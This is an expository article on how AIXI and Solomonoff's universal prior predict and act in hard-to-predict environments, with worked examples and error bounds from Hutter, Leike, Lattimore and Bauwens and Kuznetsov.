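# How Universal Agents with a Solomonoff Prior Behave in Hard-to-Predict Environments

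## What is a universal agent, and what makes an environment hard to predict?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the world it acts in. It considers every explanation of its experience that a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, drops programs that its experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. Such agents are called "universal" because their explanations cover every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it mainly as an ideal to compare with agents that people can build. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on advanced AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the theory "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence", but they acknowledge a large gap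 between it and working systems.

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed setting a sequence's prior probability by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it, which gave a general theory of prediction. Marcus Hutter combined this with sequential decision theory to define the universal agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and developed the result in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

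### The loop of action and percept

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The sequence of all actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

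Most work on learning from reward assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Universal agents do not make this assumption. Their environment may react to something the agent did a million steps ago, hide most of its state, and contain traps, which are low-reward situations that the agent can never escape.

An agent with no last step needs a way to compare endless streams of reward, since two such streams can both add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor γₖ for each step k, chosen so that the factors have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the sum of the factors from step t onward. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h is then

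V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E( γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h )

Value is the expected discounted reward from now on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value in ν after any history.

Discounting also fixes how far ahead the agent plans. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry a given share of the discounted reward:

Hₜ(ε) = the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε

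With geometric discounting at γₖ = 0.99ᵏ, the next 459 steps account for 99% of the remaining discount weight, whatever the agent's age. With γₖ = 1/k², the horizon grows with age. It takes about nine times as many steps as the agent has already taken to cover 90% of the remaining weight, so an agent at step 100 plans about 900 steps ahead. The difference matters when an action reduces reward now but increases it later.

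### Weighing explanations by their length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U is a universal Turing machine, which can run every program and serves as the reference language. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. No algorithm computes K for every string. Changing U changes K by at most a constant, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of U can matter far more for an agent.

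A theory that bases predictions on program length has to allow for programs that print a few symbols and then print nothing more. It therefore uses semimeasures, which, unlike ordinary probability distributions, let the probabilities of a string's continuations add up to less than the string's own probability. Formally, a semimeasure ν satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), and its value for the empty string is at most 1. The missing probability represents sequences that stop after x. For an agent, one can interpret it as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter treat it mainly as a technical device.

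Solomonoff's M is the semimeasure that results from feeding the universal machine with coin flips:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the probability that random input makes the machine's output begin with x. The sum counts each program only up to the last bit the machine needs to read to write x, so nothing counts twice. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). The shortest program contributes the largest term, which reflects Ockham's preference for simple explanations. Every other program that produces x also contributes, in line with Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that is consistent with the facts.

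M can also be written as a weighted sum of semimeasures. The sum includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, meaning one whose values a program can approach from below, and gives each the weight 2^(−K(ν)). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms agree up to a constant factor in sequence prediction. The weighted sum shows that, for each ν it includes, M(x) is always at least a fixed fraction of ν(x). The theorems about how fast M learns depend on this bound.

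### From prediction to action

An agent needs a version of M in which percepts depend on actions. This is the universal mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), over all environments ν in the class, with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

The double bar separates the percepts, to which ξ assigns probabilities, from the actions, which it takes as given. In words, the formula adds up the probability that each environment gives to these percepts if the agent takes these actions, and simple environments count for more. As the history grows, Bayes' rule adjusts the weights:

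w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

An environment gains weight when it assigns the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture does. A deterministic environment's weight falls to zero as soon as it predicts one percept incorrectly. A stochastic environment loses only some of its weight after an unlikely percept.

AIXI is the policy that is optimal in ξ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes this out as a single expression. For an agent that counts rewards equally up to a last step m, it says

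aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where ξ now has its program form:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p that output e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ weighs one complete course of events, past and future, and the parenthesis before it adds up the rewards still to come. Each Σ averages over a percept, which the agent cannot choose, and each max picks the best action at that point, given everything that would have happened by then. With discounting, each reward rₖ is multiplied by its factor γₖ. The past actions and percepts stay fixed.

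### One decision worked by hand

Suppose that only three programs existed. The agent has two buttons, A and B, has not yet pressed either, and receives nothing but rewards.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 0 |
| p₂ | 4 bits | 1/16 | 2/7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| p₃ | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 0 on the first press, 1 on every later press |

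Dividing each weight by their sum, 7/32, gives the shares. If only the next reward counts, A has an expected reward of 1/2. B gives a reward of 1 only under p₂, so its expected reward is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the agent presses A.

With three steps to go the answer changes. Pressing A three times yields 1.5 for certain. If the agent starts with B, it receives 1 with probability 2/7. Only p₂ fits that result, so the agent stays with B and collects 3 in all. With probability 5/7 it receives 0, which rules out p₂ and leaves p₁ and p₃ with shares of 4/5 and 1/5. Its best course is then to press A twice, for a total of 1, since another try at B would bring only 4/5 · 1/2 + 1/5 · 2 = 0.8 on average. Starting with B is therefore worth

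2/7 · 3 + 5/7 · 1 = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

and the agent presses B. (With two steps to go the figures are 1 for A and 13/14, about 0.93, for B, so A still wins.) Nobody has added a bonus for curiosity here. The agent tries B because it can use what it learns in the steps that follow.

Suppose p₃ is the true environment. The three-step agent presses B once, receives 0, goes back to A and never finds B's reward of 1. With n steps left after the failed press, trying B again yields 0.6n − 0.4 on average and staying with A yields 0.5n, so a second attempt is better only when n is at least 5. An agent that plans one step ahead always presses A. All three programs predict 1/2 for A, so this agent's predictions are perfect from the start and the programs' shares never change.

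### Why the agent's own actions cost nothing

The programs in the sum receive the agent's actions as input, so they don't have to encode them. Hutter models an environment as a machine that reads actions from one tape and writes percepts to another, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes AIXI's environments in the same way. Suppose the agent chooses between pressing A and B by coin flip for a thousand steps. A predictor of the whole record, actions included, would need about a thousand bits to encode the presses. In ξ, the presses are on the input tape, so p₁, p₂ and p₃ are still 3, 4 and 5 bits long.

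AIXI's prior therefore favours simple explanations of percepts but doesn't penalise irregular sequences of actions. Simplicity can influence what the agent does only through the rewards predicted for each action in simple environments. AIXI also doesn't predict its future actions from its past ones, because the max operators in its formula select them.

This arrangement places the agent outside the world it models. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often wrong for agents in the real world, whose computations are part of the environment.

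### Five kinds of difficulty

Percepts can be hard to predict for different reasons, and a good prediction does not always lead to a good action. Five cases need separate treatment.

The simplest case is true noise, such as a sensor that reports a fair coin flip at every step. No predictor is right more than half the time on average. The environment is still in AIXI's class, because a short program can compute the probabilities, though not the outcomes. The program form of ξ also covers this environment. A c-bit program that copies the rest of its input to its output will print any n-bit string that follows it. The program therefore gives each such string a weight of 2^(−c) · 2^(−n), which is the string's fair-coin probability times a constant.

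Pseudorandom data is indistinguishable from truly random data by any practical test, but it has a short program behind it. For example, a secure cipher can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits. The cipher and key together might take up a few thousand bits, a tiny fraction of what a million real coin flips would need. AIXI has no limit on computation, so its sum over programs includes this one from the first step. A limited agent such as AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, is not guaranteed to use it. The binary digits of π, which Hutter uses as an example of a sequence that ξ learns, are a milder case. They also look irregular and have a short program, but the rule involves no secret.

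Data that is mostly random can also contain a pattern. In a stream of coin flips where every tenth bit is set to 0, those bits are predictable and the rest are not. The average prediction score for the whole stream would be close to that for pure noise, but an agent could still earn a reward that depends on predicting every tenth bit.

Some data cannot be generated by any program. Alan Turing proved this for the sequence whose n-th bit is 1 exactly if the n-th computer program eventually halts. An endless run of coin flips almost surely has no program that prints it either, but a program can still give the correct probabilities for the flips. The halting sequence involves no randomness, yet no environment in AIXI's class describes it correctly. Whether an agent would ever meet such data is debatable. Leike thinks not, because current physical theories are computable and a finite volume with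 finite energy holds a finite amount of information. But AIXI is itself incomputable, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a second AIXI in the world would fall outside the class that the first one considers.

The remaining difficulty concerns action more than prediction. For example, a door might give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent enters a particular 20-bit code, and nothing before. An agent that never enters the code can predict "no reward" forever and always be right. A program that contains a specific code is about 20 bits longer than a program for a door that never opens, so each code starts with about a millionth of the simpler program's weight. Button B under p₃ is a smaller version of the same problem, with a code two presses long.

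## How fast does it learn when a program generates everything it sees?

Suppose a program of k bits prints an endless sequence x₁x₂x₃…, and M predicts each bit from the bits before it. M's errors over the whole sequence add up to at most about 0.69k. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the favorable results about universal agents come from it or from a similar proof.

### The bound for a computable sequence

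Let aₜ be the probability that M gives to the correct bit at step t:

aₜ = M(x₁…xₜ) / M(x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The error at that step is 1 − aₜ, which covers both the wrong bit and the possibility that the sequence stops.

The k-bit program belongs to the sum that defines M(x₁…xₙ), whatever n is, so

M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−k)

Researchers call this kind of lower bound, a fixed fraction of the true explanation's probability, dominance. Now multiply the aₜ together. Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

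a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ ≥ M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−k)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −ln a₁ − … − ln aₙ ≤ k ln 2. Since 1 − a is never larger than −ln a,

(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂) + … + (1 − aₙ) ≤ k ln 2 ≈ 0.693k

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the bound also holds for the infinite sequence. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) gives the same proof for any weighted mixture, with ln(1/w) in place of k ln 2, where w is the weight of the true explanation. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) write the bound as k ln 2 plus a constant, because they measure k on a slightly different kind of machine.

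A similar argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose each guess is the bit with the higher probability under M. When a guess is wrong, the correct bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so M(x₁…xₙ) falls by at least half. Leike points out that this can happen at most k times, because M(x₁…xₙ) starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−k). For a 100-bit program, at most 100 guesses are wrong and M's error is above 1/10 at no more than 693 steps, however irregular the sequence looks.

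No other predictor can do much better across all sequences. There are 2ᵏ sequences that consist of a k-bit string followed by zeros forever. Any predictor gets half of the first k bits wrong on average over these sequences, and most of them have no program much shorter than k bits.

### When the program generates probabilities

For a noisy source there is a true probability for the next bit, and M's error is its distance from that probability. Let μ be a computable probability measure, pₜ the probability it gives to a 1 at step t, and qₜ the probability M gives. Up to a constant factor, dominance now reads M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), so the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. This logarithm also splits into one term per step. The average of each term under μ is the relative entropy between the two predictions, which is at least 2(pₜ − qₜ)². Adding up the steps gives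 the bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

E[ (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … ] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2 + constant ≈ 0.347 K(μ) + constant

The guarantee is weaker for small errors because it bounds their squares. With a complexity of 100 bits, and leaving out the constant, M's probability can be off by 0.01 or more at up to about 347,000 steps on average, compared with 6,931 for a sequence without noise. The limit is higher with noise because a slightly wrong probability adds very little to the relative entropy when the outcome is uncertain. Predicting 0.51 for a fair coin adds only 0.0002.

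M's probabilities lead to good decisions. Suppose each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and compare M with an informed predictor that uses the true probabilities. Hutter shows that the square root of the expected total loss is larger for M by at most √(2 K(μ) ln 2), which is 11.8 when K(μ) is 100 bits. If the informed predictor has an expected total loss of one million, M's is then at most 2.4% higher. Leike proves a stronger result for wrong guesses when the true probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2. In that case, M makes at most K(μ) ln 2 / ε more wrong guesses in expectation than the informed predictor, however long the sequence runs. For 100 bits and ε = 0.1, this bound is 693.

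### A secret key and a fair coin

A pseudorandom stream and a series of coin flips can look identical to every practical test, yet M ends up treating them very differently.

When a secure generator produces a stream from a random 256-bit seed, the program for that stream consists of the generator and the seed. The seed adds at most 256 ln 2, or about 177, to the summed error, and the generator adds a constant that is the same for all seeds. If the generator takes 2,000 bits, the total is at most 1,564. A predictor that gave every bit a probability of 1/2 would accumulate a summed error of 500,000 over the first million bits.

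A simplified calculation shows when M would begin to predict the generator's output well. Suppose the only explanations were this generator with each possible seed, and a fair coin whose program is 2,000 bits shorter than the generator. Roughly the first 256 bits of data eliminate the wrong seeds, while the predictions stay near 1/2. The remaining seed, the true one, predicts every bit with certainty. The coin's weight relative to that seed's therefore halves with each further bit, and it takes about another 2,000 bits to cancel the advantage the coin got from its shorter program.

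| Bits seen | Share of the true seed | Probability of the correct next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 2^(−2000) | 0.5 |
| 2,246 | 0.1% | 0.5005 |
| 2,256 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2,266 | 99.9% | 0.9995 |

The summed error is about 1,128, or 0.5 for each of 2,256 bits. This is less than the limit of 1,564 because the proof uses ln 2, or about 0.69, for each step where the actual error is 0.5.

A few hundred bits of data are enough to identify the seed, but searching for it is hard. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, so a machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. This doesn't slow M's learning, because its formula includes the length of each program but not its running time.

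Solomonoff's bound for computable measures applies to fair coin flips instead. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the coin's probabilities as an example of such a measure. If the program that computes them is 20 bits long, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's predictions and 1/2 is at most about 7, plus the constant. M's predictions therefore converge to 1/2 with probability 1.

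Coin flips sometimes form a pattern by chance, and M then gives some weight to programs that continue it. This is rare and doesn't last. M's values for all n-bit strings add up to at most 1, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can receive more than 1,024 times its coin-flip probability. A program that predicts each bit with certainty has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting the next 20 flips right. Sterkenburg proves a guarantee that needs no assumption about the source. It uses logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. On every sequence, a weighted mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's weight. If a coin predictor has weight 2^(−20), the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits higher than the coin predictor's.

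The same formula can converge to certainty on the keyed stream and to 1/2 on the flips. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains that this is possible because different measures have different typical sequences. At most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2³⁰⁰⁰ strings of 3,000 bits can come from the generator, so a fair coin produces one of them with a probability of at most 2^(−2744). If the key were as long as the stream, with a fresh random bit for every bit of output, the two streams would no longer differ in this way, and M could do no better than 1/2.

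### From predictions to the value of a policy

AIXI's percepts depend on its actions, so the argument needs a fixed policy π. Together with the true environment μ, the policy determines a probability for every history, written μ^π. With the mixture ξ in place of μ, it determines ξ^π. The policy's own choices contribute the same factors to both, and dominance carries over:

ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(h)

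Accurate predictions of the next percept are not quite enough here, because a policy's value depends on the whole discounted future and small errors could build up over a long horizon. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962 closes this gap. Let D(h) be the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ^π and μ^π give, after history h, to any event in the future, however distant. Given dominance, D(h) tends to 0 with probability 1 as the history grows. Value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so

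| V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) | ≤ D(h) → 0

The agent's estimate of how much reward its policy will bring therefore becomes correct. Hutter proved this in his 2005 book (Theorem 5.36) for the average over histories, and Leike strengthened it to convergence with probability 1. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two steps to analyze an AIXI variant that learns to predict its own actions.

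The result is called on-policy convergence because the same π appears on both sides of the inequality and the histories come from following π. It guarantees nothing about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, the one-step agent with two buttons valued A correctly but never discovered B's reward. Likewise, AIXI's estimate V(π, ξ | h) can be exactly right while a different policy would earn far more, and the result doesn't show whether AIXI explores enough to find that policy.

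This gap does no harm in some environments. Suppose the agent guesses the next bit of a stream, sees the bit whatever it guessed, and knows that the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It can then work out what reward the other guess would have brought. With the keyed stream from the example, its average reward would rise from about 1/2 to nearly 1 around bit 2,256. With coin flips it would stay at 1/2, the most any policy can achieve.

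### When the errors come, and how large the constant is

The bound limits the total error, but not when errors occur. As Hutter writes, total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". For example, a short program can print a trillion zeros and then switch to ones. Just before the first 1, M will give another zero a probability close to 1, and the resulting error is well within the bound of k ln 2.

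Leike also considers a sequence of nothing but ones. After n ones, the probability M assigns to a 0 is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is below 1/n, but it jumps at numbers with short descriptions. For example, M assigns a much higher probability to a change after exactly 2²⁰ steps than to a change after a nearby number with no special structure, because 2²⁰ takes fewer bits to describe. These jumps become rarer and their sum is finite, but for any computable rate of decline, the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many steps. Leike therefore describes M's convergence as both fast and slow.

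*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) gives a sharper bound on the errors still to come once some data have been seen. The bound depends on a form of the complexity of μ given those data, plus a term for how untypical the data are. Hutter's example is a source that sends the same picture over and over. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the original bound allows a summed error of 693,000. After the first copy, "repeat this picture" is a very short description, so the new bound on the remaining error is a small constant. Value estimates have weaker guarantees, because the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins gives no convergence rate.

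The constant also depends on the universal machine. If a program on one machine needs a c-bit translator to run on another, the bound on summed error rises by up to c ln 2, or 693 for a translator of 1,000 bits. The theory sets no maximum for c, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the bound arbitrarily large. Hutter acknowledges that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary. He suggests first giving the predictor a large body of existing scientific knowledge, which makes the choice among reasonable machines matter less.

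Finally, k has to account for the whole sequence. When a simple rule fixes only some of the bits and the others are noise or have a very long program, we can infer little from the bound on the total about the bits the rule fixes.

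## Can it find a pattern hidden in data that is otherwise unpredictable?

In some sequences, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11 00, while the odd bits can be anything. Anyone who reads a page of such a sequence will notice the rule and predict every second bit from then on. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) listed as an open question whether M would also learn to predict the even bits if the odd bits were incomputable.

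Much of machine learning involves finding a pattern in one part of the data when the rest is unpredictable. In online classification, a learner receives an input, predicts its label, and sees the correct label before the next input arrives. Written one after another, the inputs and labels form a single sequence in which a rule determines the labels but not the inputs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, give the example of images of characters, each followed by its character code. A fairly simple program might recognize the characters, while a program that computes the probabilities of the images could be enormous or might not exist.

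### Why the usual bound is not enough

If the odd bits are coin flips, a short program computes the probabilities for the whole sequence, assigning 1/2 to each odd bit and 1 to the correct value of each even bit. The standard error bound then applies, as it does whenever the odd bits follow some computable measure.

Logarithmic loss, measured in bits, shows what changes without such a measure. Let ν be the measure that gives each value of an odd bit probability 1/2 and copies that bit to the next even bit. On n pairs that obey the rule, ν loses n bits. M dominates ν, so M loses at most n + c bits, where c is roughly the length of ν's program. If M loses a full bit on each odd bit, it can lose at most c bits on all the even bits together, so its summed error on them is at most c ln 2. But if M predicts the odd bits slightly better than chance and loses only 0.9 bits on each, the bound allows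 it to lose 100,000 + c bits on the even bits over a million pairs.

When the odd bits follow a computable measure, using their true probabilities in ν removes this slack. Otherwise, M may keep detecting partial regularities in the odd bits that no single computable measure captures. The ideal comparison predictor would predict the odd bits exactly as M does and copy them to the even bits. M would dominate this hybrid if a program could approximate the hybrid from below, but in general no program can approximate M's conditional probabilities that way.

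### Programs that break the pattern

Lattimore and colleagues solved the problem for a normalised version of M, which Solomonoff had introduced:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

The denominator is M's probability that another bit follows x, so M_norm excludes the possibility that the sequence ends. A pattern is a computable function f that maps each finite string to either a prediction of the next bit or no prediction. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if f makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are correct, M_norm's probability for the predicted bits converges to 1. This holds whatever the other bits are, even if an adversary who knows M chooses them.

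The proof looks at the programs that output x and then the wrong bit. Because f always returns an answer, one can check each program's output against f and cut it off right after the first violation. Each of these programs now prints a single finite string and stops. Programs of this kind have a universal sum of their own:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p that print exactly x and halt

Up to a constant factor, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)). It follows that M(x followed by the wrong bit) is at most a constant times m of the same string. Changing the last bit of a string changes K by at most a constant, so for a fixed bit at position n

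M_norm(wrong bit) ≤ constant · m(ω₁…ωₙ) / M(ω₁…ωₙ)

Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved the last step, that the ratio m/M tends to 0 along every infinite sequence. On a sequence of zeros, for example, M stays above a positive constant, while m falls to about 2^(−K(n)) after n zeros. On typical coin flips both tend to 0, but m does so faster, because a program that halts must also determine where to stop.

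Lattimore and colleagues cited this theorem as a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. Their own paper proves it by showing that the sum of (m/M)^γ along any sequence is finite for every γ above 1, so m/M tends to 0.

The function f may run forever on some strings, as long as it halts with a prediction or an abstention at every point of the actual sequence. For example, if the sequence consists of programs that each output at least one bit, and each program is followed by the first bit of its output, M_norm learns to predict those output bits. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails if f may also run forever there instead of abstaining. Such an f could predict the ones in the halting sequence by running the n-th program and answering 1 if it halts. No computable function can predict the ones and abstain on the zeros, because that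 would solve the halting problem.

### What goes wrong without normalisation

M itself can fail to predict repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence on which the probability M assigns to the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

The construction starts with a number n and an empty string z. It approximates M from below and, whenever M(zb) is found to exceed 2^(−n) for some bit b, appends the opposite bit to z. Each extension rules out a continuation with probability above 2^(−n), so there can be at most 2ⁿ extensions. After the last one, M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2^(−n). M(z) is far larger, because a program can compute z from n alone, and K(n) is at most 2 log₂ n plus a constant. For n = 100, ignoring constants, the two continuations together have probability at most 2^(−99), compared with about 2^(−13) for z. M therefore assigns nearly all of z's probability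 to the sequence ending there. Joining such strings for larger and larger n, then writing every bit twice, gives the sequence on which M fails.

The missing probability goes to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit. Suppose M gives 0.3 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.699 to the end of the sequence. Normalising divides 0.3 by 0.301, the total for the two bits, and gives about 0.997. Lattimore and colleagues add that on their sequence M's probability for the correct bit stays above a fixed positive constant, so choosing the likelier bit still works.

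Normalisation makes no such difference when a k-bit program generates the whole sequence, because M(x) then never falls below 2^(−k), which limits the share of programs that stop. If the odd bits are incomputable, M(x) tends to 0, so it has no such lower bound. Leike proves that M_norm(x) is at least M(x) for every string, so the standard bounds that rest on dominance also hold for M_norm. Bauwens and Kuznetsov believe that the failure depends on the version of M, and that some universal semimeasures avoid it.

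### How fast the errors shrink

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the summed error on the fixed bits has a bound in terms of the pattern's complexity, as it does when a program generates the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that it does not, even for normalised M. There is a sequence of repeated bits on which, for infinitely many N, the summed error on the even bits among the first N bits is at least

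constant · log N / log log N

This grows without limit, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no constant, it is 4.6 for a million bits and 7.5 for a trillion. They also proved that, for a given pattern, the sum is at most a constant times (log N)² (log log N)², so the average error per even bit still tends to 0.

Raising each error to a power γ above 1 before adding makes the total finite. Similarly, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum, but their squares add up to about 1.64. Because the total is finite, only finitely many errors can exceed any given size. A predictor that always chooses the more likely bit under M_norm therefore makes only finitely many mistakes on the fixed bits.

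For a pattern with a k-bit program, the bound on the sum of errors to the power γ is of order k^(2γ) · 2^(γk). With k = 100 and γ = 2, this is about 10⁶⁸, which is too large to be useful in practice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound exists.

### The game behind the bounds

Bauwens and Kuznetsov derived these results from a two-player game that they adapted from *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes* (Andreev and Kumok, 2014). Alice has a total weight of 1 to place on binary strings. Bob has a flow of 1, which starts at the empty string and can split at each step between adding a 0 and adding a 1. Write w(x) for Alice's weight on x and B(x) for Bob's flow through x. The players take turns and can only add to what they have already placed. Alice wins if the sum of w(x)/B(x) along some branch exceeds a target s.

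Alice's weights represent programs that break the pattern right after x, and Bob's flow represents the probability that supports x. The ratio therefore represents the prediction error at x.

With a target of 1, Alice opens by placing 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. Suppose she follows this with one of two moves. Had Bob known which, he could have kept every branch at exactly 1:

| Alice's second move | The only flow that saves Bob |
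|---|---|
| 1/2 on the string 1 | B(0) = 1/2, B(00) = 1/2, B(1) = 1/2 |
| 1/2 on the string 01 | B(0) = 1, B(00) = 1/3, B(01) = 2/3 |

But Bob must answer the opening first, and to avoid losing to it he must send at least 1/2 through 0. If he sends more, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1, and Alice wins by placing her weight there. If he sends exactly 1/2, he must send all of it on to 00. Alice then plays 01, which can receive at most 1/2, and the ratios along that branch add up to at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

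Bob loses because he cannot take flow back. Approximations to M have the same restriction, since they rise as more programs produce output and never fall. To prove the lower bound, Bauwens and Kuznetsov let Bob's flow be the approximations to M and have Alice play to win. M dominates the weights she places, so her win implies large errors for M. By nesting copies of the game, she can reach any target s on strings whose length is exponential in s, which gives the log N.

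For the upper bounds, Alice's weights come from M and Bob plays to win. When too many strings on one branch have a high ratio, he sends just enough flow to the deepest of them to correct this. His strategy keeps the number of strings on a branch with a ratio between 2^(−i) and 2^(1−i) below i(i + 1)2^i, which is 112,640 for i = 10. Each level i can add about 2i(i + 1) to the plain sum, so these bounds put no limit on it. If the ratios are raised to a power above 1, the contributions eventually shrink geometrically and the total is finite.

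M dominates Bob's flow only up to a factor of about 2^(−k), where k is the complexity of the pattern. Converting Bob's ratios into M's errors multiplies them by about 2^k, so the bound is exponential in k. Only the logarithm of this factor appears in the standard proof.

Andreev and Kumok used their version of the game to show that the sum of m/M along a sequence can be infinite. The sequence can be a list recording, for each number in turn, whether a certain program ever prints it. If every bit of this list is doubled, the errors on the repeated bits sum to infinity, because M(x followed by the wrong bit) is at least a constant times m(x). The odd-numbered bits that cause these errors can therefore have a short definition, though no program can compute them.

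### Will the sun rise forever?

Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply the lower bound to the old problem of how likely the sun is to rise every day from now on, given that it has risen N times. If 0 stands for a sunrise, M's probability that only zeros follow the first N zeros tends to 1 as N grows.

Now suppose that a bit from some other source arrives before each sunrise. The sun's bits are in even positions and are always 0, so M_norm's probability that the sun will fail to rise the next day tends to 0. But on some sequences these daily probabilities add up to infinity, which makes the product of the probabilities of all future sunrises 0. For example, if the probability of a failure on day n were 1/(n + 1), the chance of getting from day 1,000 to day 1,000,000 without a failure would be 1 in 1,000, and it would tend to 0 over longer periods.

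In a thought experiment, two people reason by algorithmic probability. The first sees only sunrises and random data, and becomes sure that the sun will always rise. The second also receives daily output from an unexplained black box, and may come to expect that the sun will one day fail to rise, while thinking it less and less likely that this will happen tomorrow.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the product differs from the second person's ordinary forecast because it uses the black box's bits as they arrive, while an ordinary forecast would have to average over bits still to come. The product would match the forecast of a pessimist who expects the most worrying bits. They also note that every sequence with this effect is incomputable, that a source with a computable distribution produces one with probability 0, and that the effect disappears with a predictor that treats the black box's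 bits as given and predicts only the sunrises.

### Predicting labels without predicting inputs

For online classification with M_norm, Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved a much better bound than the one for patterns in general. If a k-bit program computes the correct labels within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the label errors to the power γ is at most of order k^(1+γ) (log k)^(2γ) for any inputs. For k = 100 and γ = 2, this is about 2 · 10⁹, compared with 10⁶⁸ for the general bound. Both figures leave out constants, and the constant for classification depends on the time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a program that tells black-and-white films from colour films. Such a program could be short, whereas a realistic probability distribution over video files would be very complex.

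The improvement is possible because all classifiers predict at the same positions, the labels. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits. Suppose a predictor gives the majority answer of the remaining programs at each label. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of them drop out, so it can be wrong only about k times. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use this idea to replace nearly 2ᵏ separate patterns with k groups. The plain sum of errors can still be infinite, even when the correct label is always 0.

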